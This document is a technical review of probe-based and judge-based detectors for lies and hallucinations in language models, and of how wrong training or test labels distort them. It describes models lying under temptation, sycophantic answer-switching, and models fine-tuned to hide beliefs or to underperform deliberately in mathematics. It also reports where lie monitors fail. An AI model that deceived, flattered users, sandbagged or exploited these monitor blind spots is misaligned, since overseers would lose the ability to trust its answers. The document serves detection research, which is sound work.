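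*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies nobody had asked for, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompts in the spontaneous set gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log, the prompt warns that reporting a worker's injury will bring heavy fines, and the user asks whether the injury happened. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each response in this set as honest or deceptive. On a check of 120 responses, it agreed with a person about fabrication 85% of the time and about omission 82%. The labels for the instructed set came from the system prompt.

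A probe can use activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or from the response. The table shows which tokens each probe used in training and in the test.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.98 | 1.00 |
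| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The perfect score on instructed lies isn't surprising, because every deceptive prompt contains an order to deceive. In the spontaneous set, every prompt contains a temptation to deceive, whether or not the model then deceives. The prompt therefore reveals little about the label, which explains the score of 0.53 at its last token. A probe trained on spontaneous responses has no instruction to detect, so it has to rely on a different signal. Luikham offers a similar explanation for why these probes transferred so well, and adds that the judge's noisier labels may have helped.

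The difference between 0.98 and 0.89 doesn't isolate the effect of training on spontaneous rather than instructed lies, because the spontaneous probe learned from responses and the instructed probe from the end of the prompt. Luikham chose the prompt token for the instructed probe because it worked best, and gives no two-class score for instructed probes trained on responses. Luikham does report results for a response-trained instructed probe on the harder task of separating fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous data, it correctly identified 16% of fabrications, 39% of omissions and more than 99% of honest responses. Some of the errors may be confusions between fabrication and omission, so these figures don't show how many lies the probe classified as honest.

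Transfer also depended on the layer. In one run, the probe trained on instructed prompts scored 0.50 on spontaneous responses at layers 20 and 25, and 0.87 at layer 35. A researcher without labelled spontaneous lies would have had no direct way to tell which layer worked. The study also covers only one model and uses scenarios written by another language model, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

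### Transfer between kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects others. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical claims. They also used lies that models had produced in earlier studies, for example to conceal insider trading. With Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one kind of statement also worked well on the other four and on some of the models' lies.

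The detectors failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The model first answered a science or mathematics question without any information about the user, then answered it again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. The second response counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer and as honest if it kept its original one.

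This label takes the first answer as the model's belief. It is more careful than counting every agreement with the user as a lie, because the user may share the model's view. But an unsure model might reasonably defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject, and the procedure would still label its response a lie. Some of the failure could therefore come from labels that don't distinguish flattery from changes of mind.

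Training a model for chat seems to make the transfer worse. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version. A detector tested on a base model may therefore perform differently on the chat model developers build from it.

Ying and colleagues also built a set in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement breaks that expectation, so the set labels true statements "lie". Probes trained on ordinary statements again had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this set. A probe trained on the reversed set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below guessing, as we would expect if it had partly learned to give true statements high lie scores. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, so the probe had picked up some information about truth.

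When the team trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, the probe did well on every kind. This shows that a single linear probe can detect very different lies. But the training data included examples of every kind in the test, so the test didn't measure whether the probe would recognise a kind it had never seen.

The researchers could explain almost all of the variation in transfer by comparing the probes themselves. A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each activation, which defines a direction. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of probes trained on two kinds of data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, their similarity is

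$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The covariance gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary and almost none to those in which they hardly change. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is less useful for prediction, because it requires a probe trained on the second kind of data, which a researcher can't train without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

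### Checking the model's belief before labelling

However a response was produced, it is correctly labelled a lie only if the model believed something different. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) checks for this before counting a response as a lie. For prompted lies, it uses only TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. If the model names Canberra as Australia's capital under a neutral prompt, then answering "Sydney" under a deceptive one is probably not an honest mistake. The check is imperfect because a prompt that assigns a role might lead the model to adopt the false belief while in that role.

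Fine-tuning can also make a model say false things, but it is then harder to establish what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might believe it, believe the opposite, or have learned only to produce certain words after certain questions. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a model has no hidden belief, its responses are wrongly labelled as lies, and a detector may be correct not to flag them.

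The team therefore trained 13 models of its own that write out their reasoning before answering. One of these treats every user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The team kept a response only if the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because the models had been trained on examples of such reasoning, the team also tested two groups of models on new tasks that involve the belief indirectly. For example, one task was to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained to assume a gender behaved as intended in 60% of these tests when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

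They then tested three detectors trained on instructed honesty and deception. The first is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second asks the model "did you lie?" after its response and reads the activations at the yes-or-no answer. The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the model by the probabilities of its answers. The table shows median scores on lies produced by prompts and on lies produced by fine-tuning.

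| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three got much worse, partly because they were less able to tell lies from honest answers and partly because their thresholds suited the new data badly. The team had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 at that threshold is close to guessing, even though an AUROC of 0.75, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is well above it.

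The new lies were also about a different subject, the model's own behaviour instead of trivia. To separate the effect of subject from that of fine-tuning, Cooney and colleagues used prompts, without fine-tuning, to make models deny knowing the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later drop. The other two detectors were near chance even without fine-tuning, so the change of subject was enough to make them fail.

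A language model that read the full reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is general, because showing that a response is a lie requires finding out what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. A verified set therefore leaves out lies that no available method can confirm, and these may also be the hardest to detect. They also accept that some of their labels may still be wrong.

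### Role-play and the composition of training data

Researchers disagree about whether a false statement made in role-play should be labelled a lie, and checking the model's beliefs can't settle the disagreement. Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it is a conspiracy theorist, and the model says that the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Cooney and colleagues would not call this a lie if the model had sincerely taken on the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in its usual role as an assistant. Their reason is practical, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model has taken on the belief.

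The researchers asked each model every question five times without a role to establish its usual view, and discarded questions on which the answers disagreed with the facts. The final dataset has 8,916 responses sampled from three models. In half of the responses, the model played one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers applied eight earlier probes and one of their own. The probes differ mainly in their training data, so the study largely compares datasets.

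In the sampled data, all the false responses follow a role prompt and all the true ones follow the usual assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt. A further test used the same role prompt for both the true and the false responses. The table gives AUROCs with Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and the new one. The last column comes from a separate test described below.

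| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same role prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements after the same request | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
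| "Did you lie?" after honest and instructed false replies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe: statements, plus right and wrong answers after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The scores in the first two rows hardly changed under the same role prompt. In both of those training sets, the good and bad examples follow the same prompts, so the probe had to use the response to tell them apart. The next three training sets let the probe use the prompt, and their scores fell, two of them to below chance.

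The last column shows that even the steadier probes had learned something besides truth. In this test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The two responses are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]". Every earlier probe in the table tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because it used the required format. A model's honest answers usually follow its instructions, so training data rarely separate truth from instruction-following.

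Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe's training data to separate them, by adding questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its result on the role-play responses is better evidence, because it was trained only on supplied statements and answers and still recognised falsehoods that the models had written. Supplied examples can be enough for questions that a model can demonstrably answer correctly, if the mix of examples is right. This conclusion doesn't extend to factual mistakes, because the team had removed the questions that the models got wrong.

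In the test with a shared role prompt, the model wrote the false response in that role, but the true response came from a different context, and the character would be unlikely to say it. A probe that reacts to improbable text could fail the test for that reason alone. Other misleading cues probably remain. With Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly in all three of the team's tests for misleading cues, including the one with brackets, but scored only 0.17 when both responses followed the role prompt.

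### When two labels are the same

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to explain how a probe can learn the wrong concept from labels that are all correct. A system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally this value and a rival the opposite. Let $t$ be the secret value and $a$ the answer the game requires.

| Who asks | Secret value $t$ | Required answer $a$ |
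|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the secret value, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations the required answer always equals the secret value ($a = t$), so training the probe to predict the required answer would use the same labels and produce the same probe. If the model never makes an error, the labels for what it will say are also the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More conversations with allies wouldn't help separate these possibilities, because the labels agree in those as well.

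The difference appears only with rivals, where $a = 1 - t$. If AUROC here means the chance that the probe ranks a 1 above a 0, then for any set of scores

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_a = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_t.$$

A probe that follows the required answer perfectly will have an AUROC of 0 for the truth. Someone who mistakes it for a truth probe might conclude that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

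Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the secret value. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures of earlier deception probes.

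Aliasing doesn't guarantee failure either. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.82 and 0.97 with rivals. The labels don't determine which concept a probe will follow, and testing it on truthful conversations can't show which one it follows. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B conversations that used one wording of the prompt. The first probe was trained on that wording and the second on another. Both were right about every held-out conversation with an ally, but with rivals the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

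## What do wrong labels do to the detector trained on them?

Systematic labelling errors give a detector a false pattern to learn. Random errors don't, but they can still shift its decision threshold and increase the amount of training data it needs.

### Random errors within each class

The simplest model of label noise has two parameters. Let $r_1$ be the share of bad responses that the labeller marks good, and $r_0$ the share of good responses that the labeller marks bad. In this model, nothing about a response affects its chance of being mislabelled except whether it is good or bad. This is called class-conditional noise, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), analysed how it affects a classifier.

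The features a detector uses, such as activations, rarely settle whether a response is bad. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a response with features $x$ is really bad. Such a response gets the label "bad" either because it is bad and the labeller noticed, or because it is good and the labeller made a mistake. The probability of a "bad" label is therefore

$$\tilde p(x) = (1-r_1)\,p(x) + r_0\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr) = (1-r_1-r_0)\,p(x) + r_0.$$

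A detector trained on these labels learns to estimate $\tilde p(x)$ instead of $p(x)$. As *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) also notes, $\tilde p(x)$ is a linear function of $p(x)$. It increases with $p(x)$ as long as $r_1 + r_0$ is below 1, so both probabilities rank responses in the same order. With enough data, and a detector flexible enough to learn $\tilde p(x)$ accurately, the ranking is therefore the same as if every label had been right, and so is the AUROC on correctly labelled test data. If $r_1 + r_0$ equals 1, $\tilde p(x)$ is the same for every response and the labels contain no information, and if the sum is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

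*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) gives a matching result for classifiers trained to maximise AUROC directly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to gamma-ray astronomy, calls AUROC "immune" to class-conditional noise.

The decision threshold is not immune. A detector that flags every response with $\tilde p(x)$ above 0.5 is really flagging those with

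$$p(x) > \frac{0.5 - r_0}{1 - r_1 - r_0}.$$

The right-hand side is still 0.5 if the two error rates are equal, but it can be far from that if they differ. Two judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues each made 119 errors on the same 300 answers from Mistral-7B, of which 147 were good and 153 bad. The table shows what would happen if each judge's errors were random within each class.

| Judge | $r_1$ | $r_0$ | Range of $\tilde p(x)$ | Detector with a threshold of 0.5 |
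|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 2/153 = 0.01 | 117/147 = 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.99 | Flags everything |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 117/153 = 0.76 | 2/147 = 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.24 | Flags nothing |

Both detectors would be useless at that threshold, but with enough data both would still rank the answers correctly. A developer with some correctly labelled responses could fix either one by choosing a new threshold.

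However, "enough data" can be a lot, because noise shrinks the differences the detector has to learn. Suppose one group of responses is bad 30% of the time and another 70%, and the labeller mislabels 15% of each class. The labeller then marks 36% of the first group bad and 64% of the second, so the difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so measuring a difference 0.7 times as large with the same relative precision takes about $1/0.7^2 \approx 2$ times as many examples. In general the factor is about $1/(1-r_1-r_0)^2$. For the two judges above, the factors are 27 and 20.

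The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to $1/(1-r_1-r_0)$. It applies to a training method that adjusts the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, to allow for label noise. With such adjustments, they reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted. The guarantee is weaker for a detector trained with an unadjusted loss. They cite earlier work that found this kind of training on noisy labels promising for only two kinds of loss, neither of which is the logistic loss used to train many probes. A linear probe may also be too simple to fit $\tilde p(x)$, even if it could have fitted $p(x)$ well, so even random label errors can change how it ranks responses.

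### Errors that depend on the response

Real graders don't make mistakes at random within each class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and half of each include extra details. The grader penalizes unsupported details and marks as bad 300 of the 500 correct answers that include extra details, but makes no other mistakes. The table compares its labels with those of a grader that marks 300 of the 1,000 correct answers as bad at random.

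| Answers | Really bad | Labelled bad by the first grader | Labelled bad with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborated | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Terse | 50% | 50% | 65% |

Elaboration is unrelated to correctness here, but the first grader's labels make it look like evidence of a bad answer. The random errors raise both percentages equally, so elaboration doesn't help the detector predict those labels.

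The harm from these wrong labels depends on what else the detector can use. If its features separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it would learn that the grader marks as bad every wrong answer, 60% of elaborated correct answers and no terse correct answers, so it would still rate wrong answers as the most likely to be bad. But suppose the detector has only one imperfect clue to correctness, perhaps a sign of uncertainty in the activations, which appears in 70% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones, regardless of style.

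| Answers | Really bad | Labelled bad by the first grader | Labelled bad with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborated, clue present | 70% | 88% | 79% |
| Elaborated, clue absent | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Terse, clue present | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Terse, clue absent | 30% | 30% | 51% |

A detector trained on the labels with random errors ranks answers by the clue alone, as it would with perfect labels, and has an AUROC of 0.70. One trained on the first grader's labels has an AUROC of only 0.60, because it ranks elaborated answers without the clue (72%) above terse answers with it (70%), although the terse ones are more than twice as likely to be wrong. More labels from the same grader would make the detector's estimates of these percentages more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking, and neither would moving the threshold.

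The random errors also cause a problem, because a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all 2,000 answers. A threshold of 0.6 would fix this completely.

Some errors that depend on the response leave the ranking intact. If the chance of a wrong label depends on the response only through $p(x)$, then $\tilde p(x)$ is still a function of $p(x)$, though no longer a linear one, and the ranking is unchanged as long as that function is increasing. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) concludes that training for AUROC on noisy labels still leads to the right ranking for a broad class of such errors. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical data, restates one set of sufficient conditions as "boundary-consistent noise". A labeller whose mistakes are mostly on borderline responses could meet these conditions. The grader that penalises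 elaboration doesn't, because two answers that are equally likely to be wrong can have different chances of being mislabelled.

A judge that can't recognise errors on hard questions can do even more damage. In the earlier example of a judge with 94% agreement, 60% of responses to hard questions and 5% of responses to easy ones are bad, but the judge labels 0% and 5% as bad. A detector that could detect unfamiliar subjects would learn from these labels to associate them with good responses.

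### Random flips and keyword rules in text classification

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested both kinds of noise on BERT, a small language model that engineers fine-tune to classify text. They first replaced up to 70% of the training labels in a set of news articles on four topics with random wrong ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled test articles fell by only about 10%. BERT could still learn the topics because the wrong labels were spread over three alternatives, so even at 70% noise an article was more likely to keep its correct label (30%) than to get any particular wrong one (about 23%). With only two labels, flipping 70% would have made the wrong label more likely than the correct one.

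The systematic noise came from simple rules used to label news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. Half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

The team also examined BERT's loss on each training example, which is high when the model's prediction disagrees with the label. Under random flips, wrong labels had higher loss than right ones, and ranking examples by loss separated the two with an AUROC above 0.90. The separation was much weaker for the rule-based labels, where BERT learned right and wrong labels at similar rates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors tied to features of the text are easier to learn. For instance, if a keyword rule mislabels every text that mentions Cairo, the model can reproduce the mistake by looking for the same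 word.

The two falls in accuracy aren't directly comparable, because the English set had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set had 2,045. The results also depend on stopping training early, because even random errors do serious harm otherwise. BERT learned the general pattern first and memorised the random errors later, so the team stopped training when accuracy peaked on a separate set of noisy labels.

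### A fine-tuned hallucination detector

Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark, TRIVIA+, partly to test whether the same thing happens in hallucination detection. Three language models answered questions from five existing sets, using supplied documents. To find more errors for the same annotation budget, the team first selected questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the stored answer. Annotators then marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (making no claim relevant to the question). Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer was bad if it had at least one contradicted or unmentioned sentence. By this rule, 35% of the answers were bad. Where three annotators voted independently, their agreement was moderate (0.46 on a version of kappa for several labellers).

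Chen and colleagues made four noisy versions of these labels. One uses a judge's verdicts, which were right 74.9% of the time. The other three contain the simulated errors described earlier, each in 15% of the labels. One of these flips labels at random. The other two replace final labels with annotator votes that disagreed with them, one using votes from selected annotators and the other using votes chosen at random. The error rate in the judge's labels was therefore about 10 percentage points higher than in the simulated versions.

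They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector on each version and tested it on the final human labels. The table gives its accuracy and its F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Training labels | Labels wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | none, by assumption | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Judge | 25% | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Selected annotators' dissenting votes | 15% | 0.638 | 0.698 |
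| Random dissenting votes | 15% | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 0.732 |

All four noisy versions gave a lower F1 than the human labels, but only by 0.020 to 0.032. A detector that flagged everything would score about 0.52 on data with 35% bad answers, so the noise removed between a seventh and a quarter of the trained detector's advantage over that baseline. With 645 responses in the test set, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The paper gives no error bars for the F1 scores. Random flips produced the lowest F1 but also the highest accuracy, higher even than the human labels, which suggests that much of the variation is chance.

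According to the paper's introduction, systematic noise, "as opposed to random", hinders detection significantly. However, its results section reports no significant difference between the two, and the table supports this finding. If systematic errors were clearly worse, the judge's labels should have done the most damage, since they were also the noisiest, but training on them gave the highest F1 of the four.

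The judge marked good answers as bad more often than it marked bad answers as good. On the test set, it had a precision of 0.601 and a recall of 0.821. Among 1,000 answers, 350 of them bad, that amounts to 191 good answers marked bad and 63 bad ones marked good, or an $r_0$ of about 0.29 and an $r_1$ of about 0.18. A detector trained on such labels should flag too many answers at a threshold of 0.5. The experiment was unlikely to show this, because the team used the correct test-set labels to choose the threshold that gave each fine-tuned detector its highest F1, which largely corrects a misplaced threshold. A developer who has only the judge's labels can't choose a threshold this way, so the F1 scores may understate the harm in practice.

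Two other detectors in the study were prompted models that saw only a few labelled examples, so wrong labels had little effect on them. Noise in the labels changed their F1 by at most 0.014, and in two cases the score rose slightly.

### A claim of robustness

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, report a detector that seems almost immune to label noise. It uses the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. If $\bar h$ is the average entropy over a response and $h_{\max}$ the highest, the score is

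$$s = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set whose entropy is at most $z$. The labels are used only to choose the reference set from responses marked good.

The team tested ten models on eight question sets, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge, and flipped up to half of the labels at random before building the reference set. The median AUROC was 0.6531 with the original labels and 0.6530 with half of them flipped. They conclude that labels from a typical judge, which they say is 80–90% accurate, would not meaningfully degrade the method.

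That may be true of this method, but the result doesn't apply to detectors that learn from labels. When half of all labels are flipped at random, $r_1 + r_0$ equals 1 and the labels carry no information, so a trained classifier would fall to about 0.50. This detector kept its score because it had hardly used the labels. A version that builds $F$ from all the responses, without any labels, also scored 0.6531.

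This is because $F$ never falls as entropy rises, whatever the reference set, so a response with both a higher average and a higher maximum than another can't receive a lower score. The labels matter only when one response has the higher average and the other the higher maximum. In another test, the team replaced half of the reference tokens with tokens from bad responses, and the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.6533.

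The test also doesn't measure the effect of systematic errors by the judge, because the flips were random and the unflipped labels used for scoring came from the same judge. If GPT-4.1-nano tended to mark long answers bad, the test would count those errors as correct labels. They might even raise the detector's score, because a longer response has more tokens and so more chances of a high maximum entropy.

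### The same detector with different labels

Measuring how much the source of the labels matters requires changing only the labels while keeping the responses and the detector fixed. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) nearly does this. The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check each statement step by step, then trained a small neural network on the model's activations at the end of its check. Their method, IRIS, uses the model's stated confidence that the statement is correct as the training label, so the model judges the statement without a reference answer. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the same activations with the datasets' own labels.

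The table gives the average accuracy of both, and of the model's direct verdicts when asked to reason step by step.

| Dataset | Trained on the model's confidence | Trained on the dataset's labels | Model's direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's statements | 90.4% | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT responses labelled by people) | 70.6% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| HELM (Wikipedia continuations by six models) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 62.1% |

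On the simple statements, the model's confidence was nearly as good a source of labels as the truth. On the two datasets of text written by language models, detectors trained on the model's confidence scored 6 and 9 percentage points lower than those trained on the truth. The model's direct verdicts were also much less accurate on these datasets, so its confidence was probably a noisier label there. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found about judges grading questions they can't answer. A test on simple statements alone would have suggested that the choice of labels hardly mattered.

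The networks trained on the model's confidence also did better than the model's direct verdicts on all three datasets. A detector can therefore be more accurate than a judge similar to the one that labelled its training data. In theory, this can happen when some of the labelling errors are random. But stated confidence isn't the same as a yes-or-no verdict, and Srey and colleagues used a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, so noisy labels might have reduced accuracy more with ordinary training. Results also varied within the datasets. On one of HELM's six parts, networks trained on the dataset's labels scored 19 points higher than those trained on the model's confidence, and on another they scored almost 3 points lower. Each part had only about 120 test examples.

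A detector's score can't show how much damage its training labels did unless correct labels are available for comparison. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-2-7B, which answered about 15,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages couldn't answer. Mistral-7B judged whether the passage supported each answer, and the team trained five probes on these verdicts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 held-out answers.

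No person labelled any of this data, so the figure measures how well the probe predicts the automatic labels. The probe may have learned to detect unsupported answers, to match Mistral-7B's tendencies as a judge, or some of both. The simplest probe, which averaged the activations over all layers and tokens, scored 0.744. The more complex probes scored higher, but this could be because they detect unsupported answers better or because they match the judge's tendencies more closely.

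Salehmohamed and colleagues also recorded a second label for every answer, assigned by a rule. The rule accepted an answer if it contained a stored answer or had a similar enough embedding, and for unanswerable questions it looked for phrases such as "cannot determine". The rule and the judge tended to disagree on answers that were close to the stored one but went beyond the passage, so at least one must make errors that depend on the response. Similarity to the stored answer also predicted the test labels poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.41, or 0.59 if the scores are reversed. Training on the two sets of labels could therefore produce quite different detectors, but the team trained its probes only on the judge's labels.

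One could compare a matching rule directly with a judge by training the same probe on each set of labels and testing both versions on human labels. Adding distractors to the comparison would be harder because they replace the responses as well as the labels, so a difference in the probe's score could come from either change.

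## How do wrong labels distort a detector's measured performance?

A detector's reported score measures how well it agrees with the test labels. When some labels are wrong, the score can be too low or too high, depending on whether the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller.

### Errors unrelated to the detector's score

Let $a$ be the share of "bad" labels that are wrong and $b$ the share of "good" labels that are wrong. Assume that the detector scores mislabelled responses no differently from other responses that are really good or really bad. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that

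$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-a-b)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The formula follows from the fact that AUROC compares a random response labelled bad with a random one labelled good. Both labels are right in a share $(1-a)(1-b)$ of these pairs, and the detector ranks those pairs correctly at a rate equal to its true AUROC. Both labels are wrong in a share $ab$, where every correct ranking counts as a mistake. In the remaining pairs only one label is wrong, so the two responses are both good or both bad, and the detector is equally likely to rank either one higher.

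If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.1 = 0.82. A perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.90.

The shares $a$ and $b$ depend on both how often the labeller errs and how common bad responses are. Suppose 15% of labels are flipped at random. If half of the responses are bad, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.15, and the detector's 0.90 becomes 0.78. If only 100 of 1,000 responses are bad, 85 of them keep the label "bad" and 135 good ones receive it. Then $a$ is 135/220, or 0.61, $b$ is 0.02, and the 0.90 becomes 0.65. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula that replaces both $a$ and $b$ with the flip rate $p$, but it holds only when there are equal numbers of good and bad responses.

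Such errors don't change the expected order of detectors as long as $a + b$ is below 1, because the same formula applies to all of them. But they shrink the differences: in the last example, a true gap of 0.05 between two detectors becomes 0.018, which a small test set could easily miss or reverse.

### Errors that the detector shares

The formula no longer holds if the mislabelled responses have a feature that also affects the detector's score, as can happen in the previous section's example, where a grader wrongly marks 300 elaborated correct answers as bad.

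The table gives the AUROCs of three detectors on the same 2,000 answers. The first flags elaborated answers, the second uses only the imperfect clue to correctness, and the third was trained on the grader's labels and uses both elaboration and the clue.

| Detector | Correct labels | 300 correct answers mislabelled at random | Grader's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
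| Clue only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Trained on the grader's labels | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Random labelling errors bring detectors' scores closer together but leave them in the right order. But on the grader's labels, the best detector ranks last, behind one whose scores are unrelated to correctness. A larger test set labelled by the same grader would only make this wrong order look more certain.

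*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen with any feature that affects both the labeller's errors and the detector's scores. Its main example is length. One common detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer, and treats a low product as a sign of error. Each probability is below 1, so long answers tend to get low products. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, so the detector is counted as right when it flags correct answers that ROUGE-L has mislabelled. Rare words might have a similar effect, because the model gives them low probabilities and they are less likely to match the reference. A shared feature can also lower the detector's measured performance, if the detector gives good scores to the kind of response that the labeller wrongly rejects.

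### A judge tested on its own labels

A grader and a detector share errors most directly when they are the same model. Chen and colleagues tested five detectors on TRIVIA+ with the final human labels and with the four noisy versions described earlier. The table shows each detector's F1, then its accuracy, for three of these five sets of labels. The fine-tuned detector was trained on human labels in every case.

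| Detector | Human labels | Judge's labels | 15% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675, 0.757 | 0.763, 0.747 | 0.611, 0.578 |
| Judge without examples | 0.694, 0.749 | not applicable | 0.609, 0.664 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.692, 0.738 | 0.929, 0.930 | 0.613, 0.656 |
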